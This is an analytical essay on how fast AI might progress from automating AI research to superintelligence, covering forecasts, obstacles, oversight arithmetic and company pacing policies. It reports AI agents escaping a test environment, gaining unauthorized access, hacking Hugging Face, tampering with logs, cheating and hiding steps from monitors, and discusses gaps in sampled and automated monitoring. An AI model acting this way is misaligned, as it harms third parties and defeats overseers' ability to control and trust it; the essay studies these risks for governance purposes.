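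It is just as hard to say how much a given gain would increase what AI systems can do. Davidson and Houlden cite Greenblatt's estimate for a millionfold improvement. A company that began with 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts, each thinking at 30 times human speed, might end up with 30 million that think at 120 times human speed. The gap in ability between each of them and the best human expert would also be about three times the gap between that expert and a median one. Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition of a superintelligent AI researcher requires a gap only twice as large. If Greenblatt is right, six years' worth of progress would be more than enough for superintelligence in AI research, though perhaps not in everything else.

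In the AI Futures Project's model, the limits of intelligence usually slow progress to superintelligence only slightly. This implies that the model assumes those limits are well above its threshold for superintelligence. Someone who sets a higher threshold, or expects lower limits, could accept the rest of the model and still forecast a takeoff that stalls.

### The case for a slower or partial transition

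Christiano expects a gradual takeoff because somebody will probably build AI that speeds up research modestly before anyone builds a slightly better version that speeds it up dramatically. The worse version is easier to build, and competing companies have strong incentives to use it. By the time the better one arrives, progress has already sped up, investors have noticed, and the easiest gains from automation are gone. Progress could jump suddenly from its ordinary pace to an explosion only if the weaker versions were nearly useless.

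So far, events have followed this order. AI has sped up research at Anthropic well before it can do all of it, and people outside the company know about the speedup. But the argument leaves open how long the modest phase lasts. If AI's contribution to progress really went from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months, the modest phase could be over in another year, and a smooth takeoff could still be short.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of superintelligence, also objected that even if useful products such as self-driving cars come a few years before superintelligence, getting them approved might take longer than that, so society would gain little from the early stages. A system with harmful aims might also hide its abilities while it was still too weak to act on them, in which case people might not see gradual progress in time to prepare.

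In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technologist Ramez Naam (2026) argues more directly against an explosion. He calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, let alone run away. At a fifth of the necessary strength, the loop would turn an initial gain of 10 points into 12.5 in total, and at a tenth, into about 11. AI would still help, but people and new chips would have to supply nearly all the rest of the progress.

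Naam argues that benchmarks make AI research look easier than it is, that impressive scores bring sharply diminishing returns, and that companies need exponentially more resources to keep up the same pace. Better AI may therefore be necessary just to prevent a slowdown. For example, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year from 2022 to 2025. If hiring stopped, AI would have to multiply its employees' output by another 2.3 every year for research labor to keep growing at the same rate.

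In September, Naam saw no signs of acceleration. METR's November assessment found one at Anthropic, though Google DeepMind's steady capability index still fits Naam's view. METR's result is also compatible with a weak loop, because Anthropic kept adding people and chips, and more chips make AI a better research assistant whether or not the loop can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' central estimate of the loop's strength was higher than Naam's, at about 60 percent of the required level, but their least favorable inputs gave about a quarter, close to the top of Naam's range.

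Even Naam expects AI to improve much faster than almost any other technology, and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated its progress. The economics writer Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, is agnostic about whether an intelligence explosion will happen and doubts that the question matters much in practice. He expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike either way. For planning, though, it matters a lot whether the transition ends in 2028 or 2040.

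Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes a path to superintelligence that takes decades. A shortage of compute limits how quickly AI improves, while regulations and the time it takes to build factories limit how quickly AI changes the economy. AI gets a little smarter, automates a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and uses the new chips to get a little smarter again. *AI 2027* responds that smarter researchers get more from the same compute. About half of AI's gains since 2020 came from better algorithms, so if algorithms improved ten times as fast and the number of chips stayed fixed, AI would still progress five times as fast. This holds only if the researchers can make algorithms improve that much faster without more chips for experiments.

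The transition could also be partial. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended tasks. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence.

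AI's successes in 2026 fit that description. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. Lance Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, reports that the proof was machine-checked. As with the rewriting of Bun, a computer could check much of the work. If the chasm keeps growing, AI might far surpass people in mathematics and programming while remaining mediocre at strategy, management and much of science. It would then fall short of superintelligence, though it could still be very powerful.

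One reply is that the feedback loop needs only AI research, much of which is easy to check. Systems that become excellent researchers could then look for ways to learn open-ended tasks. Kokotajlo and Lifland already allowed for such a gap, giving a 30 percent chance that going from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher would require new scientific ideas, perhaps because research is much harder to grade than code. They guessed that people would need about five years to find those ideas, or one year if research went five times faster.

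That estimate could be badly wrong, since nobody has a reliable way to train AI on questions that take years to answer. Narayanan has said there would be very strong evidence against parts of this view if AI systems inside the companies were rapidly taking over the work of team leaders, making purchasing decisions and moving large sums of money.

### Four routes and seven obstacles

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which can operate at the same time and reinforce one another. They don't forecast how long the step will take.

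The first route to superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues describe is to keep adding compute, data and larger models. Even if no single model ever got smarter than a person, they find it hard to deny that millions or billions of AGIs, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would amount to superintelligence. By their definition, a superintelligence has to do in about a year what tens of thousands of experts could do in ten. For 30,000 experts, that is 300,000 years of work, which would take 300,000 researchers one year. Chan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI could already generate enough tokens for 20 million researchers, more than 60 times as many, so the step might be short. But Genewein and colleagues put AGI at the level of the median human, and no number of median people is sure to outperform a large team of experts.

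The second route is a new kind of AI, which might learn from much less data or use much less energy. Nobody can predict when researchers will find one. In the third route, superintelligence emerges from groups of AGI agents that divide up their work, just as a research institute can solve problems that none of its members could solve alone. Human groups gain a lot from specialization, but it's an open question whether groups of nearly identical AI agents would too.

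Recursive self-improvement is the fourth route, and it can work in three ways. First, AI can write better code and designs for its successors, the version in most forecasts. Second, it can produce knowledge, tools and training data that make later systems more capable without any change in design. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, reached superhuman strength at chess and Go this way, by learning from games it played against itself. Third, agents can specialize, which frees resources for more agents and further specialization. Estimates of r based on algorithms may leave out the second and third ways, and so underestimate the strength of the feedback loop.

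Any of seven obstacles could slow or stop progress. AI companies could run out of good data, money or energy, and research could get too hard. The others have had less attention in forecasts of takeoff.

- Today's neural networks may not be enough, even with further training and better tools. Continued research might fix that, and AI weaker than AGI could help.
- AI learns mostly from concepts that people have already formed, so it may be poor at inventing new ones. Large groups of AI systems might still get far beyond AGI without overcoming this.
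- As AI gets better than its judges, it may become impossible to grade its work quickly and reliably. AI can help with the grading, but Genewein and colleagues call a general and safe solution an open problem.
- Accidents, misuse or public anger could lead governments to slow AI down on purpose, though competition between countries pushes the other way.

The grading problem is the most serious for a short takeoff because it would directly affect recursive self-improvement. If better systems can't be told from worse ones, the loop may stall or even go backward. Kapoor and colleagues see the same weakness in open-ended tasks, and the people who identified it here think superintelligence may well be coming.

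Genewein and colleagues treat the size of every obstacle as an open question, and no historical precedent shows where growth will flatten. The obstacles would have to block all four routes to prevent superintelligence altogether, but only the routes that work without many new chips to prevent a takeoff of a few months. So it's consistent to be fairly confident that superintelligence will eventually follow AGI and still doubt that it will follow within a year.

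### From the laboratory to the world

Even if a company had superintelligence, factories, hospitals and governments would change more slowly than AI's capabilities. Davidson's 2023 report distinguished growth in what AI can do from growth in its effects. Davidson expected that if AGI reliably did what people wanted, companies would take about ten years to go from using AI for 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks to using it for more than 95 percent. New technologies usually take decades to spread, workers and organizations would resist being replaced, and many people would be reluctant to let AI make important decisions. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan likewise expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on what AI can do.

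Superintelligence would also face physical limits. Genewein and colleagues warn that it wouldn't necessarily be able to cure aging, build arbitrary objects out of atoms or restore the climate. Many experiments can't run faster than the chemical or biological processes they study. For example, a drug that AI designs in an afternoon would still need human trials.

But a superintelligent system could have some effects without any factories. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI system that found, confirmed and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of Linux, the operating system that most servers use. A superintelligent system looking for flaws to exploit could do damage as fast as software runs. It might also be very good at persuading regulators and managers to remove barriers that would slow it down.

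If a company believed that AI could soon speed up its research, it might also keep its best systems to itself, because using its chips for research could earn more in the long run than selling access to customers. AI's effects on the economy would then stay small until the company released a much more capable system, possibly all at once. Davidson expected the effects to come even more suddenly if AI pursued its own aims, since they would no longer depend on people adopting it. Davidson gave about a 15 percent chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy when it first became able to disempower humanity.

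## What would have to be settled before the transition begins

Even if everyone saw a fast takeoff coming, there might be little time to plan once it began. If AI capabilities started improving ten times as fast as they do today, then during the year it took to pass a law, AI would advance as much as it would in ten years at today's rate. That would be like writing a law for the AI of 2016, when chatbots could barely hold a conversation, and applying it to the AI of 2026.

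If a company ran 1,000 AI agents and each took 20 actions a minute, such as editing a file or starting an experiment, together they would take 1.2 million actions an hour. A person who spends 30 seconds on each action can check 120 an hour, so the company would need 10,000 reviewers, or ten for every agent, to check every action.

These numbers are illustrations rather than forecasts, but companies already run that many agents. Chan and colleagues describe an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. The company had set about 1,200 agents to work separately on hacking tests. The agents communicated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to get private information, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Someone reviewing the agents one at a time could easily have missed the coordination.

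If a company checks one action in a thousand, chosen at random, ten reviewers can keep up. If 1 percent of all actions break a rule, the reviewers will see about 12 violations an hour and soon learn that something is wrong. But if a single agent does serious damage in ten actions, the chance that the sample includes any of them is about 1 percent.

Automated review, in which another AI system reads every action and passes the suspicious ones to people, can do better at catching rare faults. If it flags 1 percent of the actions, 100 reviewers are enough. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) monitored 1,601 runs by AI agents doing safety research and threw out the 2.4 percent, about 38, in which they found cheating. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and others had tried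 to hide a rule-breaking step from the automated review itself. Nobody knows how many runs involved cheating that went undetected. The monitor that approved the agents' code was the same model as the agents, Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared their blind spots.

People would have to find out beforehand how often such a monitor fails, because at 1.2 million actions an hour they can't check its work as it goes. A company could require human approval before any action that nobody can undo. But if an agent works six times as fast as a person, it could do an hour of human work in the time it spends on a ten-minute wait, and a company in a race would be tempted to drop the rule.

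### A century of change in ten years

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, looks at the same mismatch across all of society. It argues that AI that can do research would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years, and perhaps in only a few.

To show what that would mean, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The Second World War lasts about seven months. People walk on the moon less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific. The Cuban missile crisis is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Kennedy's brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that having to decide within 24 hours would have led them to take a quite different and much riskier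 course.

People don't think, learn or negotiate ten times as fast just because technology advances ten times as fast. If everything sped up equally, history would take the same course, only sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to a century in which technology advances at its normal pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

Their forecast comes from the same kind of growth equation as the estimates of r. By their calculation, a century of progress in ten years requires research effort to grow 600-fold over the decade, or almost double every year. Once AI does as much research as all human researchers combined, research effort grows fivefold a year even in their conservative scenario, or about 10 million-fold in a decade. If slow experiments and scarce equipment raise the requirement to 10,000-fold, this growth would still exceed it by a factor of about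 1,000.

The equation sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so the margin may be smaller than it looks. The forecast is also an average over all fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a century's worth of progress could arrive even if medicine and particle physics stood still, provided that fields like mathematics and computer science advanced enough. Governments would probably face fewer hard decisions in that case than if progress brought new weapons and much longer lives. Chan and colleagues note that slow experiments, supply chains and regulation could also hold technology back. Planning could still be very hard at a fraction of the predicted speed, since 30 years of change in ten would be three times the pace institutions are used to.

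### What can be left to later AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse partly accept the argument that it is enough to work on safety now and leave other problems for later, since a safe superintelligence could presumably solve them. If AI will soon find new drugs much faster than people can, they see little point in hiring more people to search by hand now. They would also leave most work on nanotechnology for later.

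But some problems could arise before the AI that could solve them. A politician or chief executive might use AI of intermediate ability to take control of a country, and would then also control the superintelligence that came later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arise before the danger of AI seizing power by itself, because a takeover is easier with the help of people who already have some power.

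Some solutions also take years, however good the advice, because governments have to negotiate treaties and leaders have to learn enough to judge what AI tells them. If elections come every four years and takeoff lasts one year, there is a 75% chance that no election falls during takeoff, so whoever is in office when AGI arrives will probably still be in office when superintelligence does.

Early rules can last a long time. The last significant international agreement on outer space has remained almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected countries to make major new agreements by around 2027. Rules written now for a few asteroid mines might still apply when AI makes mining possible on a huge scale.

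Other agreements are possible only while nobody knows which country will get superintelligence first. The United States and China could each promise to share power and benefits if they win. A guaranteed 20 percent of the world's resources may be worth much more to a country than a 20 percent chance of getting all of them. Once one country has superintelligence, it has no reason to sign. It might not have much reason to keep an earlier promise either, and MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that such promises are very difficult to make credible.

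Early work can also affect when AI help becomes available and who can use it. In 2025, American and British civil servants working on sensitive matters couldn't easily use the best models available to the public. A government that changed its purchasing and secrecy rules only after takeoff began might lack AI advice in the months when it most needed it.

*Which questions can't we punt?*, a post from other researchers at Forethought, would leave much more for later. It recommends postponing questions about the late stages of the transition unless there is a specific reason not to. These include the welfare of AI systems, the division of outer space, and the alignment of superintelligence, which means getting it to pursue the aims people intend. It recommends that researchers concentrate on decisions people have to make before AI makes strategy research a hundred times more productive. The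 post's guess is that this might take about five years.

The two works disagree about space less than they seem to. MacAskill and Moorhouse mainly want to influence the next space treaty before it sets a precedent, while the post is mostly about dividing up galaxies and concedes that building coalitions early might help.

A reader commenting on the post estimates how much work to postpone. If there is a 50 percent chance that AI will do over a hundred times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, working on it now is worth about half as much as it would be otherwise. If the chance is 90 percent, it is worth about a tenth as much. Assuming each doubling of the work on a question is equally valuable, people should cut their total work on it to a half or a tenth, rather than stop entirely.

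The commenter doubts that many questions reach 90 percent confidence, because outsiders might not have access to the best AI, or AI might become good at engineering long before it becomes good at philosophy. One of the post's authors thinks higher confidence is often reasonable. The calculation applies only to thinking, and according to another comment, defenses against disease have long lead times that better thinking may not shorten.

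### Whether safety work and government speed up too

AI could speed up the response to AI as well as AI development. Chan and colleagues expect this to work best where the defense is also software. An AI system that finds security flaws can also write the fixes, so attackers and defenders may speed up together. But each organization still has to install the fixes, and slow procedures can leave it exposed.

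In biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one patient at a time. Suppose AI designs both in an afternoon, cases double every five days, and the first doses take 100 days to make. Cases would double 20 times before then, a millionfold increase if nothing else slowed the spread. Faster thinking doesn't remove most of that delay, but building the factory in advance might.

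The order in which abilities arrive also matters. Chan and colleagues warn that models able to help make biological weapons might come before good safeguards against misuse. But society would have more time if AI surpassed people only in narrow fields at first.

Governments can use AI too, and Chan and colleagues cite research in which it helped people find common ground in political discussions. But suppose a law takes six months of drafting and analysis, then six months of consultation, debate and votes. Even if AI made the drafting and analysis instant, the law would still take six months. If AI were progressing at ten times today's pace, it would advance in that time as much as it now does in five years. A legislature could shorten the debate, but people use that debate to decide what they want.

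The strongest evidence here that safety research can keep up comes from Chen and colleagues. They had AI agents try to rid small language models of ten faults, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and following instructions hidden in documents. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, inventing training methods and testing them on benchmarks. In all ten cases, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

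Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. But the conditions favored the agents. The researchers had up to eight hours each but couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues also chose faults that benchmarks can measure, which makes this work unusually similar to capabilities research.

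Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that other alignment research will be much harder to hand over to AI systems, even if those systems don't deliberately sabotage it. Researchers can test a model's ability, but they can't safely give a very capable model power to see whether it would misuse it. They have to judge from indirect evidence, which people often do badly.

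AI trained on human approval learns to avoid the mistakes that people notice, so most of its remaining mistakes are ones people miss. Later experiments eventually expose such mistakes in many sciences, but in alignment research, a company might already have released a dangerous system by then.

Bowkis and colleagues also warn that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose five studies each have a 20 percent chance of wrongly concluding that a model is safe. If their errors are independent, all five will be wrong about one time in 3,000. But if there is a 10 percent chance that a shared false assumption misleads every study, all five will be wrong at least one time in ten. A company that treated the studies as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 300.

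In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. He argues that AI could do a huge amount of the research that experiments or formal methods can check, and that people could use the results to automate the conceptual part safely. Alignment theory also needs few chips, so a shortage of compute would hold it back less than it would hold back capabilities research.

Safety research will probably speed up unevenly. Suppose research on capabilities and research on measurable faults both go ten times as fast, but judging whether a new system is safe enough to release goes only twice as fast. A year of takeoff would then bring ten years of progress in capabilities and two years of progress in making that judgment.

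### Research that has to happen in order

Adding researchers may not speed up some kinds of safety research. *A note about differential technological development* (Soares, 2022) illustrates this with made-up figures. Suppose solving alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 consist of five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people help. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Bringing AGI forward by two years would be fatal, even if doing so completed all 900 person-years of divisible work.

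Soares thinks many people can study the behavior of AI systems in parallel, but theory and new concepts have to develop in sequence. In mathematics and physics, a new generation has sometimes had to grow up with half-right concepts before anyone could replace them. Some readers objected that these fields are unusually sequential, and that engineering often speeds up in wartime. Soares' figures are only an example, and they don't show how much of alignment research is like theoretical physics rather than engineering.

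The speed of a single AI system matters more for this argument than the number of copies. A system that worked six times as fast as a person, day and night, would do 25 years of full-time work in about a year.

*Some thoughts on automating alignment research* (Lukas Finnveden, 2023) illustrates how running many copies of an AI could increase total research far more than it speeds up any single line of research. It assumes that one second of a researcher's work takes 100 tokens, which ten copies can write in parallel, ten tokens each. It also assumes that the available chips produce 20 million tokens a second and that each copy writes 50 a second. Together, the copies would then do as much work as 200,000 people, but any single line of research would move only five times as fast as a person's. A company that used a one-month lead to pause and work on alignment would gain about 17,000 person-years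 of research in total, but less than two years of sequential work, even compared with someone who works 40 hours a week.

So fast AI could solve a 25-year problem during a one-year takeoff, but with almost no time to spare. The company would have to use AI on the problem from the first day, when it would also be tempted to use the same systems to improve capabilities. The AI would have to invent the missing concepts, an ability that Genewein and colleagues list as a possible weakness. The calculation also leaves out the time spent waiting for experiments.

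### Plans that rest on wrong guesses

Planning early also has risks. *Which questions can't we punt?* argues that people can't usefully reason very far ahead, and that some plan for superintelligence as if it will arrive in a world otherwise much like today's. Even short-range forecasts change quickly, as the AI Futures Project's predicted dates did in 2026.

Wrong guesses do more harm when they are written into lasting rules, because a treaty that stands for 60 years keeps its mistakes in force for that long. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that rules for space could be temporary, or could apply only under certain conditions, such as once the space economy reaches 1 percent of the size of Earth's.

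*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* recommends a mix of work that makes sense whether AGI arrives next year or after 2040. The same approach can address uncertainty about takeoff speed. The table sorts some preparations by how useful they would be in a slow and a fast takeoff.

| Preparation | If takeoff lasts decades | If takeoff lasts a year |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine factories and disease monitoring | Help against ordinary epidemics | May be the only defense ready in time |
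| Secure AI tools and training for officials | Improve everyday government | Give officials AI advice from the start |
| Better ways to judge research that no benchmark can settle | Improve safety research | Show how far to trust AI's safety research |
| Legal limits on using AI to seize power | Prevent smaller abuses | Nobody may have time to write them later |
| Emergency plans with an agreed trigger | Add little, since there is time to pass laws | Save months |
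| Deals to share power with rivals | Matter less, since rivals have time to catch up | Possible only before one side wins |
| Chips set aside for safety research | Companies can add them as needed | Let the research start on the first day |

The first four rows are easy to justify because they don't depend on a forecast of takeoff speed. The other three are useful mainly if takeoff is fast, so their cost matters more. If the chance of a one-year takeoff is 10 percent, an emergency plan for it is worth having only if its benefit in that case would be at least ten times its cost. Writing and rehearsing a plan would probably meet that standard, but keeping a large share of a company's chips idle for years probably would not. The company could instead use those chips for other work until takeoff began.

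Some preparations could do harm if they rest on a wrong guess about how abrupt takeoff will be. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that speeding up algorithmic progress now might make an explosion start earlier but peak at a lower speed, because less room for software improvement would remain. By Soares' reasoning, research that has to be done in sequence would lose years before AGI that it couldn't get back. Speeding up progress could be worth doing if takeoff would otherwise be too abrupt to handle, but if takeoff would have been gradual anyway, the main effect would be to leave less time for that research.

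Emergency plans are useful only if people recognize the emergency, and they may never agree that takeoff has begun if each advance is modest. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore propose choosing a sign in advance, such as AI doing half of the work of machine learning researchers. Measuring such a sign is difficult. For example, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its research work in August, but the company decided for itself what counts as leading. Company thresholds, capability limits and reporting rules could all provide a trigger, but governments could rely on one only if outsiders could check the measurement it depends on.

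## Ways to pace AI research done by AI

Some AI companies have promised to act when AI starts to speed up their research, and in 2026 people inside and outside the companies proposed stronger rules. Each rule needs a trigger, a consequence, and someone to check that the company follows it. So far, the companies have mostly set their own triggers and judged for themselves whether they have reached them.

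### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic reaches its threshold for automated AI research if its models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also reaches the threshold if AI capabilities start improving twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to research, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

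Progress that is twice as fast covers in one year what used to take two. In Anthropic's example, effective compute that used to grow ninefold a year would then grow 81-fold. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress is 1.9 times as fast, which would mean about 65-fold growth a year by the same calculation.

The comparison must be with both the fastest pace that lasted for at least three generations of models and the pace Anthropic would have expected without much help from AI. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. In July, Anthropic clarified that a steady or slowing pace wouldn't count, even if progress were dramatically faster than it would be without AI.

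Anthropic reasons that if AI only makes up for a slowdown from other causes, the two effects could keep cancelling out. But if the slowdown had a temporary cause, such as a chip shortage, progress could double as soon as the shortage ended, and the threshold would have given no warning.

Reaching the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to slow down. The company plans to carry out ambitious security projects, test its models' behavior systematically, and keep logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems will search for signs of trouble. It also plans to publish Risk Reports on all this, reviewed by at least one outside expert.

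Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole, but doesn't promise to meet these recommendations by itself. It says developers should be able to argue convincingly that not even the most powerful states could cause a catastrophe by stealing their models, that no insider, including the chief executive, could misuse them, and that the models haven't acquired dangerous goals. Anthropic warns that AI might have done much of the research behind such an argument and might have manipulated the evidence.

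Anthropic's chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. Anthropic must get a full outside review only if it concludes that a model has crossed the threshold and the public report leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, can also ask for one. So Anthropic's own judgment about the threshold largely determines whether outsiders must check its work.

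That judgment is now very close. METR found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, but Anthropic privately estimated a speed-up of just below 2 and, according to Brinsa, thought that figure was more likely too high than too low. METR suggested that calling the speed-up roughly 2 would have been more informative than calling it less than 2. In early November, Anthropic told potential investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its S-1, the document that US companies file before selling shares to the public. Cotra reads METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

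The uncertainty in these estimates is much larger than their distance from the threshold of 2, so relying on that single threshold leaves a lot to the evaluator's judgment. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold has been hard to define and that it might make sense to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and have less demanding consequences.

Timing is another weakness. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports only every three to six months. It has also promised an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analyzed. But if progress were ten times as fast as today, AI would advance as much in those 30 days as it now does in ten months.

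Keeping a model from the public doesn't slow down research either. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic didn't plan to release an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. The company wasn't slowing development broadly. An unreleased model can still write code and run experiments to help develop its successor, so a rule that applies only at release would miss most of the feedback loop.

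### Promises to pause

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped this pledge. One executive said it made no sense to take on such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

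Anthropic (2026) presented the February rewrite as a way to keep what had worked in the old policy and make its decisions more transparent. It mainly argued that if careful developers pause while others continue without strong protections, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models.

Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay development in two cases, both of which depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has a model past the research threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development as needed until it can argue convincingly that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

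Neither promise covers a situation that seems quite likely, in which a rival is close behind and outsiders don't know how good its precautions are. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the decision to the company when competition is strongest.

OpenAI set a much higher threshold with a stricter consequence. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework put the top threshold for self-improvement at either a superhuman AI research scientist or a pace, sustained for several months, that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI said it would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A company could pass Anthropic's threshold, which is twice the old pace, long before it reached OpenAI's.

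The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework had two warning levels for AI research. The main responses to them were stronger security against theft and a review of the safety case before large-scale use inside the company. Unlike a rule about releases, that review could take place before a model started speeding up research.

Promises of this kind have often been vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic's framework, before the February rewrite, scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 percent. New laws increasingly rely on these frameworks to hold companies to account, so weak promises can weaken the laws.

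### A limit on how capable AI may become

On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

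Altman and Brockman argue that companies need shared rules so that careful ones don't fall behind. OpenAI says that when an agent escaped from a closed test environment in September, the company stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time, and that this pause came "at a real competitive cost". So a company can pause alone, at least briefly, but Altman and Brockman don't expect the industry to rely on that.

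To measure capability, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text that it hasn't seen in training. If pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 50 percent has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. If the probability is always 25 percent, the perplexity is 4.

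In practice, OpenAI uses the logarithm of perplexity. The company measures it on a collection of its own internal source code (Cornelißen, *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, 2026). The log-perplexity figures below come from *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026). The percentages are calculated from them, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms and averages over tokens.

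| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | Ability OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | |
| A later model | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Not yet reached | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Further transformative abilities, which OpenAI expects |

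A limit would have to be very precise, because only ten percentage points separate the model behind the first ChatGPT from one that produced new mathematics. The step from 0.76 to 0.70, where OpenAI expects the next big change, is smaller than the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The same model also gets different scores on different texts, so companies would need a shared test that none of them had trained on. OpenAI can hardly give its competitors its source code for this purpose.

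In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for the measure on the grounds that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that other methods mainly put that intelligence to use. OpenAI's scores improved much faster in 2026 than before, and the company thinks that as soon as 2027, the prediction phase of training could produce many fundamental advances in quick succession.

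As a measure for pacing takeoff, perplexity has a big advantage over computing power. It falls whether a model improves through more compute or better algorithms, whereas a software intelligence explosion might never reach a limit on chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for one of the measures to use. He quotes a METR employee who prefers it to compute for this reason but isn't sure it is the right measure for pacing.

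However, perplexity doesn't reflect many of the ways AI systems improve. OpenAI itself says that reasoning step by step doesn't lower a model's perplexity. For example, the gap of 14 index points between GPT-6 Astra's low and max effort settings comes from how much the model reasons before it answers, so perplexity presumably wouldn't show it. It also wouldn't show gains from better tools or from software that lets a thousand agents work together.

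The most serious problem with using OpenAI's measure to limit AI research is that it applies to a model before reinforcement learning, the training by trial and error that already works well in mathematics and programming. A company that had reached its perplexity limit could put all its spare chips into this training and build a much better AI researcher without breaking the rule. Cheating might be even simpler, since a company could submit a version of its model that predicts the test text badly but otherwise works just as well.

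The published scores still have some use despite these problems. A sudden fall in perplexity would be a sign of rapid progress even if steady scores proved nothing, and companies could combine perplexity with tests of what finished models can do. But Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

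### A limit on speed

A cap on how capable AI may become does not limit how fast it reaches that cap. Ord has suggested limiting how much capability may rise in a month, and Chan and colleagues list a speed limit on capabilities growth as one option.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, or about 21 percent a month. If a limit held growth to that rate, a millionfold gain would take six years. In the earlier example of a software explosion, it took less than five months.

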